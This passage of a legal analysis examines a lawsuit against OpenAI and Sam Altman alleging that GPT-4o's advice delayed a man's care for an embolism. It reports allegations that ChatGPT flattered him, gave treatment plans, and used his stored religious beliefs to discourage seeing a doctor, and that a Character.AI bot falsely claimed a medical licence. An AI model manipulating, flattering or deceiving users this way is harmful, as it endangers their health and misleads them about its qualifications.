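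The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one on March 31, 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that a law regulating talk therapy according to the counsellor's viewpoint must pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Den Haese's *The First Amendment in Therapy* says the Court ruled that the ban likely violates the First Amendment when applied to certain forms of talk therapy.

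Unlike Colorado's ban, Section 2052 doesn't favour one medical opinion over another. An unlicensed person breaks it whether they diagnose dysautonomia or a blood clot. *Chiles* therefore doesn't automatically require strict scrutiny here. *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* (Mauler and Osorio, 2026) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the majority opinion, called the question before the Court "a narrow one".

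Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will make it harder for states to defend laws regulating medical practice against free-speech objections. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* goes further, warning that even ordinary malpractice standards could face strict scrutiny when they restrict what a professional tells a patient. That would threaten the negligence claims too, since a damages award for bad advice also penalises speech.

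The earlier case *Hines v. Pardue* (2024) is closer to Winters' facts. A federal appeals court sided with Hines, a retired Texas veterinarian who had advised pet owners online without physically examining their animals. It held that the state's examination rule restricted his speech and failed even intermediate scrutiny. OpenAI could compare his advice with ChatGPT's, but Hines was a trained professional, and Texas had not shown that his advice hurt any animals, whereas Winters alleges that he nearly died. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

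The breadth of Winters' theory makes the constitutional problem worse. If ChatGPT practises medicine whenever it assesses a user's symptoms, it also broke the law when it gave the advice that led Bethany Crystal to go to an emergency room. A judge could avoid that result without striking down section 2052 by ruling that it doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. Courts often interpret statutes narrowly to avoid constitutional questions, and such a ruling would defeat this claim just as effectively.

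### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania is testing a similar theory in a case where a chatbot much more clearly posed as a doctor. Its Department of State sued Character.AI's developer on May 1, 2026. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) reports that a state investigator created an account and found a character called "Emilie", whose profile read "doctor of psychiatry". According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a fake number. ArentFox Schiff describes the number as a physician assistant's, which doesn't match the state's account.

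Like Winters, Pennsylvania relies on a licensing law. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* notes that the state cites its decades-old Medical Practice Act and no AI statute. But a regulator seeking an injunction doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt, so Pennsylvania avoids the causation problem in *Brown*. Pennsylvania also has a specific false statement about a licence, which Winters lacks.

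Winters has the better argument about who was responsible for the chatbot's behaviour. A user created the Character.AI character, so the company can try to blame that user for the character's false title. OpenAI built GPT-4o itself, so it can't make that argument.

A Pennsylvania ruling would not bind a San Francisco judge, and one based only on the false licence number would help Winters little. A ruling that a company can practise medicine through the advice its software gives, whatever title the software uses, would help him more.

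## Why Sam Altman is sued personally

To hold Altman personally liable under California law, Winters has to prove that Altman himself did something wrong, because being OpenAI's chief executive does not make him liable for everything the company does. In the first five claims, Winters alleges that Altman took part in the company's misconduct. In the seventh, which names only Altman, Winters alleges that he took over OpenAI's safety work before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and did it carelessly.

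### When an executive is liable for a company's wrongs

The main authority is the California Supreme Court's *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn* (1986). A woman owned a home in a large condominium complex. During a wave of crime there, and after a burglary in April 1980, she and her neighbours asked the board for better outdoor lighting. The board did nothing, so she installed her own lights, and the board ordered her to remove them. The new lights shared a circuit with the old ones, so she had to switch off both to comply. That night an intruder raped and robbed her.

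She sued the directors as well as the owners' association. The court held that directors and officers are not liable merely because of their position, but that the company does not shield them from their own wrongs either. A plaintiff must show one of two things:

- the officer specifically authorised, directed or took part in the wrongful conduct
- the officer knew, or should have known, that a hazard under his control could injure the plaintiff, and carelessly failed to act.

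The plaintiff must also show that a prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. An officer has a defence if he reasonably followed expert advice or reasonably left the decision to a subordinate.

Winters relies on the first route. Tech Justice Law alleges in paragraphs 142, 154 and 172 of the complaint that Altman "personally accelerated the launch of GPT-4o", overruled the safety team and cut months of testing. If that is true, Altman took part in the conduct and could hardly claim that he followed expert advice. The ordinary negligence claims against him would probably survive a demurrer.

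Proving them may be harder. The Village Green directors knew about a particular danger, because they had received complaints about the dark courtyard and knew of the burglary there. Winters alleges that Altman knew the testing was inadequate, but doesn't allege that anyone warned him about medical advice. Paragraph 158 refers to Altman's "acknowledgement" that many people use ChatGPT for such advice, "as described above", but the earlier paragraphs don't describe any such acknowledgement.

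The second route may suit Winters better because it could cover what Altman knew in 2025. On April 27 of that year, less than six weeks before Winters' first dizzy spell, Altman wrote on X that recent updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying" and that fixes were coming. The post, which the complaint doesn't mention, suggests that Altman knew about a fault in the model and had some control over the repair. Winters would still have to show that Altman should have seen a physical danger in that fault, and OpenAI withdrew the worst update within days.

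*Frances T.* was a negligence case, so it gives less support to the two strict-liability claims. Strict liability normally falls on businesses that make or sell a product, and OpenAI's lawyers can argue that Altman personally sold nothing. The fifth claim, about practising medicine without a licence, has a similar gap because Winters repeats the launch accusation but doesn't connect Altman to any diagnosis.

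### The evidence about the launch

According to paragraphs 204 to 206 of the complaint, Altman took charge of safety work so that OpenAI could release GPT-4o one day before another company's model, and ordered his staff to finish in days a process that normally took months. In the seventh claim, Tech Justice Law makes only the allegations in paragraph 203 "on information and belief". It states the others as fact and names no witness or document, although the claim describes events inside OpenAI that Winters could not have seen.

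OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to release the model before Google's event.

The allegation about testing matches a Washington Post report from July 2024. Some members of the safety team told the newspaper they had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One person said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI employee who worked on the tests confirmed that the team had done them in one week, but thought that was long enough. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

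These accounts support the claim of a rush, but the hurried tests were meant to detect catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so longer tests might not have revealed anything about dizziness or blood clots. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4o system card that outside testers worked with versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. That report and the accounts of a rush could both be accurate, because the outside testing was separate from the one-week evaluation.

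The allegation that Altman personally took over the safety work has the least visible support. The Post attributed the launch date to OpenAI's leaders generally, and even if Altman set it himself, that would not show that he ran the safety tests.

Tech Justice Law also quotes people who had worked at OpenAI, but their words prove less about the launch than the complaint suggests:

- **Jan Leike**, whom the complaint calls "Jen", co-led a team working on the control of future, more powerful AI. He resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticising the company's priorities over several years and did not mention GPT-4o's tests. Altman replied that Leike was right that there was "a lot more to do", which is not an admission that he had rushed this model.
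- **William Saunders**, a research engineer, described safety work as "rushed and not very solid". The complaint gives no source for the quotation and places it after the launch. Saunders had left OpenAI in February 2024, so he could not have watched the final tests himself.
- **Altman** allegedly called the company's factions "tribes". The complaint gives no source for this either, but The Atlantic traced the word to an email he sent to staff in 2019, five years before the launch.

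Paragraph 206 also alleges that OpenAI wrote GPT-4o's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in a matter of days. OpenAI first published the Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before the launch. The company said at the time that it had not yet used the document in that form to train models, though parts came from earlier training guidelines. If so, drafting errors could not have made the launch version of GPT-4o more dangerous. The Model Spec also instructed models to provide information on medical subjects without giving regulated advice, and ChatGPT allegedly did the opposite with Winters. He could therefore cite it to show what OpenAI considered proper behavior, but that would undercut his criticism of how it was written.

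### The elements of negligent undertaking

The seventh claim comes from an old rule, often called the Good Samaritan rule, that a person who volunteers to help someone must do it carefully. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, extends the rule to third parties. For example, someone who does protective work for a company may owe a duty to the people the work protects.

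Paragraph 207 closely follows the wording of section 324A, though Winters' lawyers don't cite it. In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc.* (1998), the California Supreme Court divided the rule into five elements, which the table applies to Altman.

| Element | What Winters alleges | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Altman undertook to provide services to another, in this case OpenAI. | He voluntarily took over the leadership of its safety work. | 203–204 |
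| He should have recognised that the services were necessary to protect third persons. | OpenAI owed consumers duties about safety and had set up teams to meet them. | 201–202 |
| He failed to use reasonable care. | He ordered the work finished within days, against his experts' advice. | 205–206 |
| His carelessness caused physical harm. | It made GPT-4o more dangerous and was a substantial factor in Winters' injuries. | 206, 208 and 210 |
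| He increased the risk, took on a duty that OpenAI owed, or caused harm through someone's reliance on his work. | He increased the risk and took on OpenAI's duty. | 207 |

The remaining paragraphs, 200 and 209, incorporate the earlier allegations and add that Winters used GPT-4o in a foreseeable way. He doesn't allege reliance, probably because he didn't know who supervised the tests.

### Whether a chief executive undertakes his own company's work

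OpenAI's lawyers can object that a chief executive who directs safety work is doing his job. Paragraph 203 seems meant to answer this objection by alleging that nobody expected Altman to have a substantial part in that work. But in paragraph 5, Tech Justice Law alleges that Altman, as chief executive, directed GPT-4o's "safety policies". California lets plaintiffs plead alternative versions of events, but a jury may find it hard to believe both.

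Winters may not need to prove that Altman was a volunteer. Section 324A covers paid services as well as free ones, and the law treats a company as separate from its officers. In 2018, the California Court of Appeal considered whether a safety consultant hired by an employer owed a duty to the employer's workers. According to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson, a consultant can be liable without taking over all of the employer's safety obligations. Altman could therefore be liable even if OpenAI's safety teams kept some responsibility. Unlike Altman, though, the consultant was an outsider hired specifically to work on safety.

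Chief Justice Rose Bird came closer to Altman's position in a separate opinion in *Frances T.* She reasoned that an officer takes on a company's duty to outsiders if the company delegates that duty to him and he accepts it and begins the work. Under that test, Winters would want to prove that safety was part of Altman's job, the opposite of what he alleges in paragraph 203. No other justice joined her opinion, so a trial judge doesn't have to follow it.

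OpenAI's records may contain better proof that Altman accepted a safety role. Two weeks after the launch, the board appointed him to a new Safety and Security Committee, which the complaint doesn't mention. His membership would help Winters show an undertaking, but OpenAI could argue that any undertaking ended when Altman left the committee in September 2024, well before Winters fell ill.

If Altman personally ordered the cuts, Winters can probably hold him liable through the third claim, for negligent design. The seventh claim, for negligent undertaking, would then add little, but it could matter if the other negligence claims failed for lack of a product defect. The state Supreme Court's August 2026 decision about Gilead's HIV drug requires a defect in any products-liability claim, and Winters could argue that negligent undertaking is not a products-liability claim. OpenAI would answer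 that any claim about the safety of its product is a products-liability claim, whatever it is called.

### From the 2024 launch to the 2025 advice

The embolism occurred fourteen months after the launch, and *Artiglio* shows how such a gap can defeat an undertaking claim. Dow Chemical had studied the toxicity of silicones for Dow Corning, a company it partly owned, mainly in the 1940s and 1950s. Dow Corning began trials of silicone breast implants in 1962 and later sold them. Women who blamed the implants for injuries sued Dow Chemical over its research. The court found that Dow Chemical had owed them no duty because any consequence for them had been "exceedingly attenuated and remote" when it did the research.

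Altman's alleged conduct was closer to the product, and closer in time to the injury, than Dow Chemical's was. Dow Chemical never made the implants and did most of its research before anyone had designed them, whereas Altman was allegedly preparing a particular model for public release. He also still ran the company when Winters fell ill. The court ruled against the women suing Dow Chemical only after both sides had gathered extensive evidence, and it recognised that what a defendant agreed to do can be a question of fact. Winters may therefore get past a demurrer even if he loses later.

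The updates are harder to explain. Tech Justice Law describes changes to GPT-4o in January, March and April 2025, and blames a memory feature that OpenAI introduced after the launch. Dow Corning similarly had its own scientists by the time it sold implants, and the court counted that against the women. If the 2025 updates made ChatGPT's advice dangerous, Winters should ask who approved them, and the complaint doesn't allege that Altman did.

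Winters' own chats also make it harder to blame Altman's haste. GPT-4o gave a cautious answer about his numb thigh five months after the launch, and by his account the treatment plans began only in February 2025. If Altman's haste had built a fault into the model, the fault should have been there from the beginning, although it might have appeared only in longer or more personal conversations.

Winters must also show that Altman made things worse than they would otherwise have been. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a man injured at a road junction sued private contractors over a delay in installing traffic signals. The California Supreme Court ruled for the contractors because their delay had not made the junction more dangerous than it already was. OpenAI can argue that without Altman's intervention, it would have released GPT-4o a few months later, and Winters would still have been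 using it in June 2025. He therefore has to prove that more testing would have made the model safer.

Winters could link the launch to the embolism with evidence that OpenAI's staff had planned tests of medical advice, that Altman cancelled them, and that nobody carried them out afterwards. The harm from the rushed launch would then have continued into 2025, whatever the updates changed. Without such evidence, the link looks too weak to support the seventh claim.

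### Court rulings involving Altman and other founders

The 2026 rulings in ChatGPT injury cases involving Altman have mostly concerned procedure. In April, for example, Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit continue on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, Suzanne Adams' son. Altman and other defendants had sought dismissal because of overlap with a state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so Seeborg did not decide whether Altman was personally liable.

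The order coordinating the San Francisco suits, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Altman among the defendants but addresses where the cases should be heard. Late in 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company itself responsible.

An earlier ruling against the founders of Character.AI is of limited help to Winters. In the Garcia case in 2025, Judge Anne Conway kept the company's two founders in the suit because their personal involvement with the product gave the Florida court jurisdiction over them. Tech Justice Law called this "especially notable" for future cases against founders, but Conway was not deciding whether the founders had done anything wrong. The San Francisco court already has jurisdiction over Altman because he lives there.

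### What naming Altman could change

As a defendant, Altman must answer written questions under oath and hand over relevant documents, which could include messages on his personal phone. If he were only a witness, Winters could still subpoena documents from him but could not send him written questions, which California allows only between parties.

Naming Altman also makes it easier to question him in person. In *Liberty Mutual v. Superior Court* (1992), a state appeals court restricted depositions of top executives who have no special knowledge of a dispute. Altman could hardly rely on that restriction in a claim about his own decisions. Even if the judge dismissed him from the case, Winters could argue that only Altman can explain why he set the launch date.

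Altman's conduct could also affect punitive damages against the companies, because California generally requires proof that a senior figure committed or approved the misconduct. Winters could offer that proof without suing Altman, but he would have to sue Altman to get a separate award against him.

Winters probably doesn't need Altman's money to recover damages. The California Supreme Court justified personal liability partly by the risk that a company might be unable to pay, but OpenAI probably can. Delaware law, which governs the OpenAI companies, lets a corporation cover an officer's legal costs and some damages if he acted in good faith. Altman may therefore pay little himself unless a jury finds serious misconduct.

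The prospect of testifying about the launch could still make a settlement more attractive to him and to OpenAI. The complaint doesn't show whether Winters' lawyers sued him for that reason or for publicity. They also named Altman and made a negligent-undertaking claim in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), filed a month earlier. Fortune reported that the heirs of Soelberg's mother alleged that Altman "personally overrode safety objections", and the Florida Department of Legal Affairs is also seeking to hold him personally liable. The repetition suggests that the lawyers are using a standard theory, which could be a pressure tactic or a sincere view of who was responsible.

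### The unnamed employees and investors

Like Altman, the ten unnamed employees can be liable for their own carelessness, but Winters must show what each one did. Paragraph 6 covers everyone from executives to engineers and joins its accusations with "and/or", so it doesn't commit him to any particular accusation. An engineer who ran a shortened test on orders would have a much better defence than the person who shortened it.

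The ten investors are even less likely to be liable. Shareholders aren't normally liable for a company's wrongs, and urging a company to release a product sooner is ordinary commercial pressure. In *PMC, Inc. v. Kadisha* (2000), a trade-secrets case, the California Court of Appeal said that investors who were also officers and directors could be personally liable if they had taken control of a company and knew of its unlawful conduct. Winters alleges that OpenAI's investors knew an early launch would mean less testing, but he doesn't allege that they controlled the company.

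If a plaintiff genuinely did not know a person's identity or role, California lets the plaintiff name that person later and treats them as part of the original suit. Winters could therefore add an employee whose name emerges from OpenAI's documents after July 2027, when the normal two-year deadline for his injury suit would fall. He may never use this option, and his lawyers listed no unnamed defendants on the cover page of the Lines complaint.

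## The claim that ChatGPT invaded his freedom of thought

In his eighth claim, Winters alleges that OpenAI violated his right to privacy under Article I, section 1 of the California Constitution by designing GPT-4o in a way that intruded on his mind. He mainly alleges that ChatGPT used stored facts about him to influence his decision about whether to see a doctor, whereas privacy suits usually involve a defendant who learned or revealed too much about the plaintiff.

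The claim doesn't require a court to treat ChatGPT as a product or OpenAI as a medical practitioner, so it could survive even if rulings on those questions ended several of the other claims. ArentFox Schiff calls it a "mental autonomy theory rooted in established privacy doctrine". Applying that doctrine to persuasion by software would extend it considerably, though the doctrine itself is established.

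### A constitutional right against companies

Most constitutional rights restrict only the government. California voters added privacy to the state's list of inalienable rights in November 1972, after a ballot pamphlet warned them about information-gathering by "government and business". In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn* (1994), the California Supreme Court relied on that pamphlet to hold that people can also sue private organisations for violating the right.

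The plaintiffs in *Hill* were Stanford athletes who objected to drug tests in which an official watched them urinate. They won in the lower courts and lost in the state Supreme Court, which set out three elements that a plaintiff must establish:

- a legally protected privacy interest
- a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances
- conduct by the defendant that amounts to a serious invasion of privacy.

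The judge decides the first element as a question of law, while the other two mix law and fact, so OpenAI's best chance of ending the claim early is to argue that the law protects no such interest. The *Hill* test still governs. Trellis, a legal research site, cites the state Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Williams v. Superior Court* for the same three elements.

### Control over facts and control over decisions

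The California Supreme Court divided privacy interests into two classes. Informational privacy is control over sensitive facts about oneself. Autonomy privacy is the freedom to make intimate decisions, or carry on personal activities, "without observation, intrusion, or interference". In *Hill*, asking athletes about their medication affected their informational privacy, and watching them urinate affected their autonomy privacy.

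Winters relies mainly on autonomy privacy. In paragraph 216 of the complaint, Tech Justice Law describes his interest as control over his own thoughts and decisions, including decisions about his health.

The most concrete facts supporting this theory involve Winters' religion. His lawyers use his faith to show how ChatGPT allegedly steered him. He doesn't allege religious discrimination, and the court wouldn't have to judge anyone's theology. One of ChatGPT's stored notes recorded his belief that people should focus on "trusting God more" rather than themselves. ChatGPT then described staying in the recliner as faithfulness and suggested that his fear might not come from God. Such messages could lead a man with that belief to see his fear as a spiritual failing rather than a reason to call a doctor. In Tech Justice Law's press release, Winters says ChatGPT "manipulated my own language and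 beliefs because it knew I was a pastor".

The complaint doesn't show that the stored notes produced those messages. According to paragraph 48, ChatGPT also mirrored his "style of communication". A chatbot can pick up religious language from the current conversation without any memory of earlier ones. Testing GPT-4o without the stored notes could help distinguish between the two explanations.

Studies disagree about how much personalisation adds to an AI model's persuasiveness. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in about 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those details, it did about as well as people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational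 AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation added very little, while how developers trained and prompted a model mattered much more. Both studies measured opinions on public issues after short conversations, so neither tested the effect of weeks of messages on someone who was frightened.

Winters might have a stronger argument based on informational privacy, which the California Supreme Court called the "core value" behind the 1972 amendment. The ballot pamphlet condemned "misusing information gathered for one purpose in order to serve other purposes". Winters could argue that he revealed his beliefs while studying the Bible and that OpenAI's software used them to influence a medical decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Privacy* (2023) similarly argues that the privacy right covers training AI models on personal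 information that people never knowingly gave for that purpose.

Another 2026 suit against OpenAI makes a conventional informational privacy claim. The Deep Dive's *Class Action Accuses OpenAI of Routing ChatGPT Queries to Meta and Google* reports a California woman's allegation that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' queries and email addresses to those companies without consent. Her claims include invasion of privacy under the state constitution, according to International Business Times UK.

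An informational privacy claim would be closer to settled law than the one Winters brought, but his lawyers mention it in paragraph 212 and never develop it. Such a claim would still have weaknesses. Winters doesn't allege that OpenAI disclosed anything to outsiders, and OpenAI could answer that it used his information for its announced purpose, since it told users that the memory feature would tailor later responses.

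### How far the polygraph case reaches

The main authority for the autonomy theory is the California Supreme Court's *Long Beach City Employees Assn. v. City of Long Beach* (1986). In 1982, city officials suspected that someone was stealing from the payment machines at a boat ramp. After marked money disappeared from the machines and a police investigation failed, the city ordered 26 employees to take polygraph tests, and most complied under threat of dismissal.

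Winters' lawyers quote the court's best-known line: "If there is a quintessential zone of human privacy it is the mind." They leave out the next sentence of the opinion, in which the court explains that people need to be able to "exclude others" from their mental processes. They then claim that this privacy includes "autonomy, self-determination, and freedom of thought". Those words are the lawyers' own, although they appear in the same indented passage as the quotation. In paragraph 217, the lawyers also misquote the court as calling the mind "the most quintessential zone".

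The court was concerned with forced disclosure. A polygraph records a bodily reaction even when the person stays silent, and an employee who refused a question risked looking dishonest. The judges also considered future technology, including machines that might read thoughts from brain signals, but their concern was still about thoughts being collected.

Winters alleges that ChatGPT changed what he thought. This is a different kind of intrusion from forcing him to reveal his thoughts, which ChatGPT didn't do. He can argue that both take away a person's control over his own mind, and that protection against mind-reading would be worth little if companies could freely manipulate that mind. The ballot pamphlet's statement that privacy protects "our thoughts, our emotions" gives him some support, but the California Supreme Court found that language too vague to offer much guidance.

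*Long Beach* is also weaker authority than the complaint suggests. The court struck down the polygraph testing on equal protection grounds, because state law protected private employees and "public safety officers" from such tests but not other public workers. It said polygraph tests intrude on privacy but left open whether these tests violated the right to privacy. Chief Justice Rose Bird criticised the majority for "abandoning the privacy analysis". An appeals court later cited the case in *Los Angeles Police Protective League v. City of Los Angeles* (1995), but for its limits on polygraph testing.

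A footnote in *Hill* may help Winters more. The trial judge had found that the drug rules interfered with athletes' ability to treat themselves with over-the-counter medicines. The California Supreme Court rejected that argument partly because it saw no evidence that the rules had kept any athlete from getting necessary treatment. This implies that a private organisation could invade someone's privacy by obstructing medical care. In her *Long Beach* opinion, Bird likewise listed adults' control over major medical decisions among the interests that California's privacy laws protect.

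However, neither passage is about advice. The athletes' association could disqualify a player for taking a banned medicine, but ChatGPT had no power to stop Winters from seeing a doctor.

### The presumption in the complaint

In paragraphs 216 and 217, Tech Justice Law asserts that Winters satisfies all three elements and that this creates a "presumption" of a privacy violation. OpenAI would then have to justify its conduct with a "compelling interest". The wording closely follows the fifth claim, about practising medicine without a licence, where the presumption comes from the Evidence Code. Neither Article I nor *Hill* creates such a presumption for privacy.

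Under *Hill*, Winters has to prove every element of his claim. OpenAI can defeat the claim by disproving any one element or by proving that the invasion was justified because it furthered a legitimate competing interest. Winters could then respond that OpenAI had a workable alternative that affected his privacy less. The complaint is correct that OpenAI would have to prove a justification, but only after Winters had proved his case.

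The complaint also sets the standard too high. The California Supreme Court requires a compelling interest to justify an "obvious invasion" of something fundamental to personal autonomy, such as freedom from forced sterilisation. When the affected interest is less central or genuinely disputed, courts balance the two sides' interests. The trial judge in *Hill* had demanded a compelling interest from the athletic association, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It also dismissed *Long Beach*'s mention of a compelling interest as dictum, a remark unnecessary to the decision.

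SCOCAblog's *California's constitutional privacy guarantee needs a reset* argues that the California Supreme Court misread the voters' intent in *Hill* and should disavow the decision. The ballot pamphlet did say that only a "compelling public need" should override privacy. But a San Francisco trial judge has to follow *Hill*.

If Winters' claim reached the balancing stage, a court might still favour him. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in personalisation, but it could have kept his medical history available while preventing ChatGPT from using his religious beliefs to discourage him from seeking care, with little loss to users.

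### Consent and voluntary disclosure

OpenAI can argue that Winters consented, because he typed in the information, left the memory feature on, bought a subscription in June 2025 and could have stopped at any time. In *Hill*, the athletes' signed consent forms weakened their claim. The California Supreme Court also said that a privacy interest may count for less when the plaintiff can choose freely among competing providers. Winters could have used another chatbot or seen a doctor.

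Winters replies that he agreed to something narrower. The athletes received a description of the testing procedure before they signed, whereas Winters agreed to personalised answers and says he reasonably expected that they would not undermine his independent judgment. Similarly, a patient who mentions his faith to a doctor doesn't consent to the doctor using it to talk him out of a second opinion.

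The objection that Winters disclosed his secrets voluntarily is weaker. It would matter a great deal if he were complaining that OpenAI had learned them, but he objects to how ChatGPT used them. *Hill* recognised that an organisation can misuse sensitive information without disclosing it widely.

OpenAI's consent argument may also have to wait for evidence about what the company told users. In *Sheehan v. San Francisco 49ers* (2009), season-ticket holders challenged pat-down searches at football games. A lower court ruled that they had consented by buying tickets when they knew about the searches. The California Supreme Court revived the case because it needed more facts about the searches and the team's reasons for them.

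### Persuasion and manipulation

The hardest objection to answer is that Winters doesn't clearly distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Friends, advertisers, doctors and pastors all try to influence people, often by using what they know about them. If strong, personal advice about medical care invades privacy, then so did the message that sent Bethany Crystal to an emergency room. Whether the advice turned out to be right is a question for negligence law, so a court can't distinguish the two cases on that basis alone.

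Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer a possible test in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, whereas persuasion gives people reasons they can consciously weigh.

Winters fits part of that definition. He was ill, afraid and distrustful of doctors, and ChatGPT's religious messages gave him little medical evidence to evaluate. But he could read every message and knew he was using software. He would need to show that something important was hidden from him, perhaps how ChatGPT used his stored profile or whether OpenAI had trained it to keep him talking.

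California's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn.* (1988), which the complaint doesn't cite. Two former members of the Unification Church said that recruiters had hidden their connection to the church until the pair were already under its influence. The court allowed the fraud claims to continue because they challenged the deception, not the church's beliefs. *Molko* shows that judges can examine religious persuasion without ruling on religion. It also suggests that Winters needs to identify a specific deception, which makes his theory look more like fraud than invasion of privacy.

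### Seriousness, residence and damages

Even a real invasion supports a claim only if it is an "egregious breach" of social norms. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home hid a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The California Supreme Court ruled against the two employees who used the office, because the surveillance was "drastically limited" and the employer had good reasons for it. The alleged intrusion on Winters was much less limited, since it lasted for weeks and involved his beliefs and an urgent medical decision. OpenAI's motives are less clear. If the company was trying to build a helpful assistant and did so carelessly, a judge may find no egregious breach.

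The complaint exaggerates when it alleges that OpenAI "completely impaired" Winters' ability to decide about treatment. He repeatedly asked whether he needed a doctor, noticed when ChatGPT contradicted itself about medication, and called for help on July 13. It would be easier to prove that ChatGPT distorted his judgment.

OpenAI could also object that Winters lives in Florida, since the ballot pamphlet described a right for "every Californian". Winters can answer that the constitution itself refers to "all people" and that OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

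Finally, Winters may not be able to recover money under this claim. The athletes in *Hill* sought an injunction, though the decision discussed with approval an earlier case in which a student sued a private university for damages over the release of his transcript. In *Clausing v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1990), however, a state appeals court refused damages under the privacy clause. If damages are available, Winters could seek compensation for the distress of losing control over a medical decision, even if a jury found that ChatGPT's advice did not cause his embolism. As drafted, the claim doesn't ask for this compensation separately.

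## The unfair-competition claim and the relief sought

Winters brings his sixth claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), under which private plaintiffs can win only restitution and injunctions, not damages. A judge decides the claim without a jury. Winters' lawyers rely on the UCL for every change they want OpenAI to make, including destroying GPT-4o and pausing ChatGPT Health.

### Unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices

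A business violates the UCL if its practices are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and Tech Justice Law alleges all three.

A practice is **unlawful** if it breaks another law. Winters' lawyers rely mainly on the ban on unlicensed medicine, as in the fifth claim. In paragraphs 195 and 196 of the complaint, they also accuse OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence by using "open-ended prompting and clinical empathy" to change how Winters felt and behaved. The psychology licensing statute defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship", a phrase the lawyers leave out of their quotation. This accusation is weaker than the one about medicine because Winters went to ChatGPT about dizziness and doesn't say he thought it was giving him therapy.

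California courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair to consumers. Some ask whether it conflicts with a policy found in a specific law, while others weigh its harm against its benefits. Winters invokes both tests. For the policy test, he cites the medical licensing law and the 2026 law on AI systems that imply they are licensed, but the 2026 law took effect after his injury and is weak evidence of the state's policy in June 2025. On the balance of harm and benefit, OpenAI will point to the many people who find ChatGPT's health answers useful. Winters would have a stronger argument if he challenged a narrower practice that benefits hardly anyone, such as discouraging sick people from seeing a doctor.

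A practice is **fraudulent** if it is likely to deceive reasonable consumers, even if the business didn't intend to deceive them. But the California Supreme Court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that the person suing must have relied on the deception. Winters' lawyers quote messages such as "I've got your back" and "You're never alone", which they say promised emotional support that software could not provide. Few adults would take those phrases as evidence that ChatGPT had feelings.

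The more promising allegation, in paragraph 198, is that OpenAI promoted GPT-4o's safety features while knowing that they routinely failed. But Winters doesn't identify any safety claim that he read. In paragraph 192, he also alleges only "on information and belief" that he thought ChatGPT was qualified to give medical advice, which is an odd way to plead his own belief.

### Lost money or property

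A private plaintiff can sue under the UCL only if he "has lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*. California voters added this requirement in 2004. Even a serious injury doesn't meet the requirement unless it also cost the plaintiff money or property.

Winters' payments for ChatGPT Plus are the simplest loss to prove. In the leading case, *Kwikset Corp. v. Super. Ct.* (2011), a man had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The California Supreme Court held that a buyer who relies on a false label and would not otherwise have bought the product has lost money, even if the product works. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so Winters had probably paid $20 or $40 by July 13, 2025, which would be enough to show a loss.

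However, his lawyers mention the subscription only in a footnote, not in the sixth claim. They don't say why he bought it or what OpenAI had told him. Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* (2026) describes a California appeal in which people paid a $41.50 application fee and complained that they never received a copy of the report it covered, but failed to show a loss under the UCL. Winters therefore needs to connect his payment to a deception, for example by alleging that he would not have subscribed if OpenAI had been honest about GPT-4o's medical advice.

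For the sixth claim, Tech Justice Law instead argues in paragraph 189 that Winters gave OpenAI "valuable personal data", which it needs for training, in exchange for access to GPT-4o. Federal judges in Northern California once rejected arguments that personal information is property under the UCL, but in *Brown v. Google* (2021) one of them accepted that losing control of it can be an economic loss. State judges are not bound by either view. Midpage's *Ballejos v. Meta Platforms* (2025) summarises a Facebook user's suit over data that reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The trial court dismissed the suit for lack of economic injury, and she appealed.

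Winters' version has further problems because he received the service he exchanged his data for, still has the information, and doesn't allege that OpenAI misled him about training on it. The data argument could still help him seek to have his data deleted. A judge can order a business to restore property it took unfairly, so if Winters' data is property, he can present deleting it as a way of returning it.

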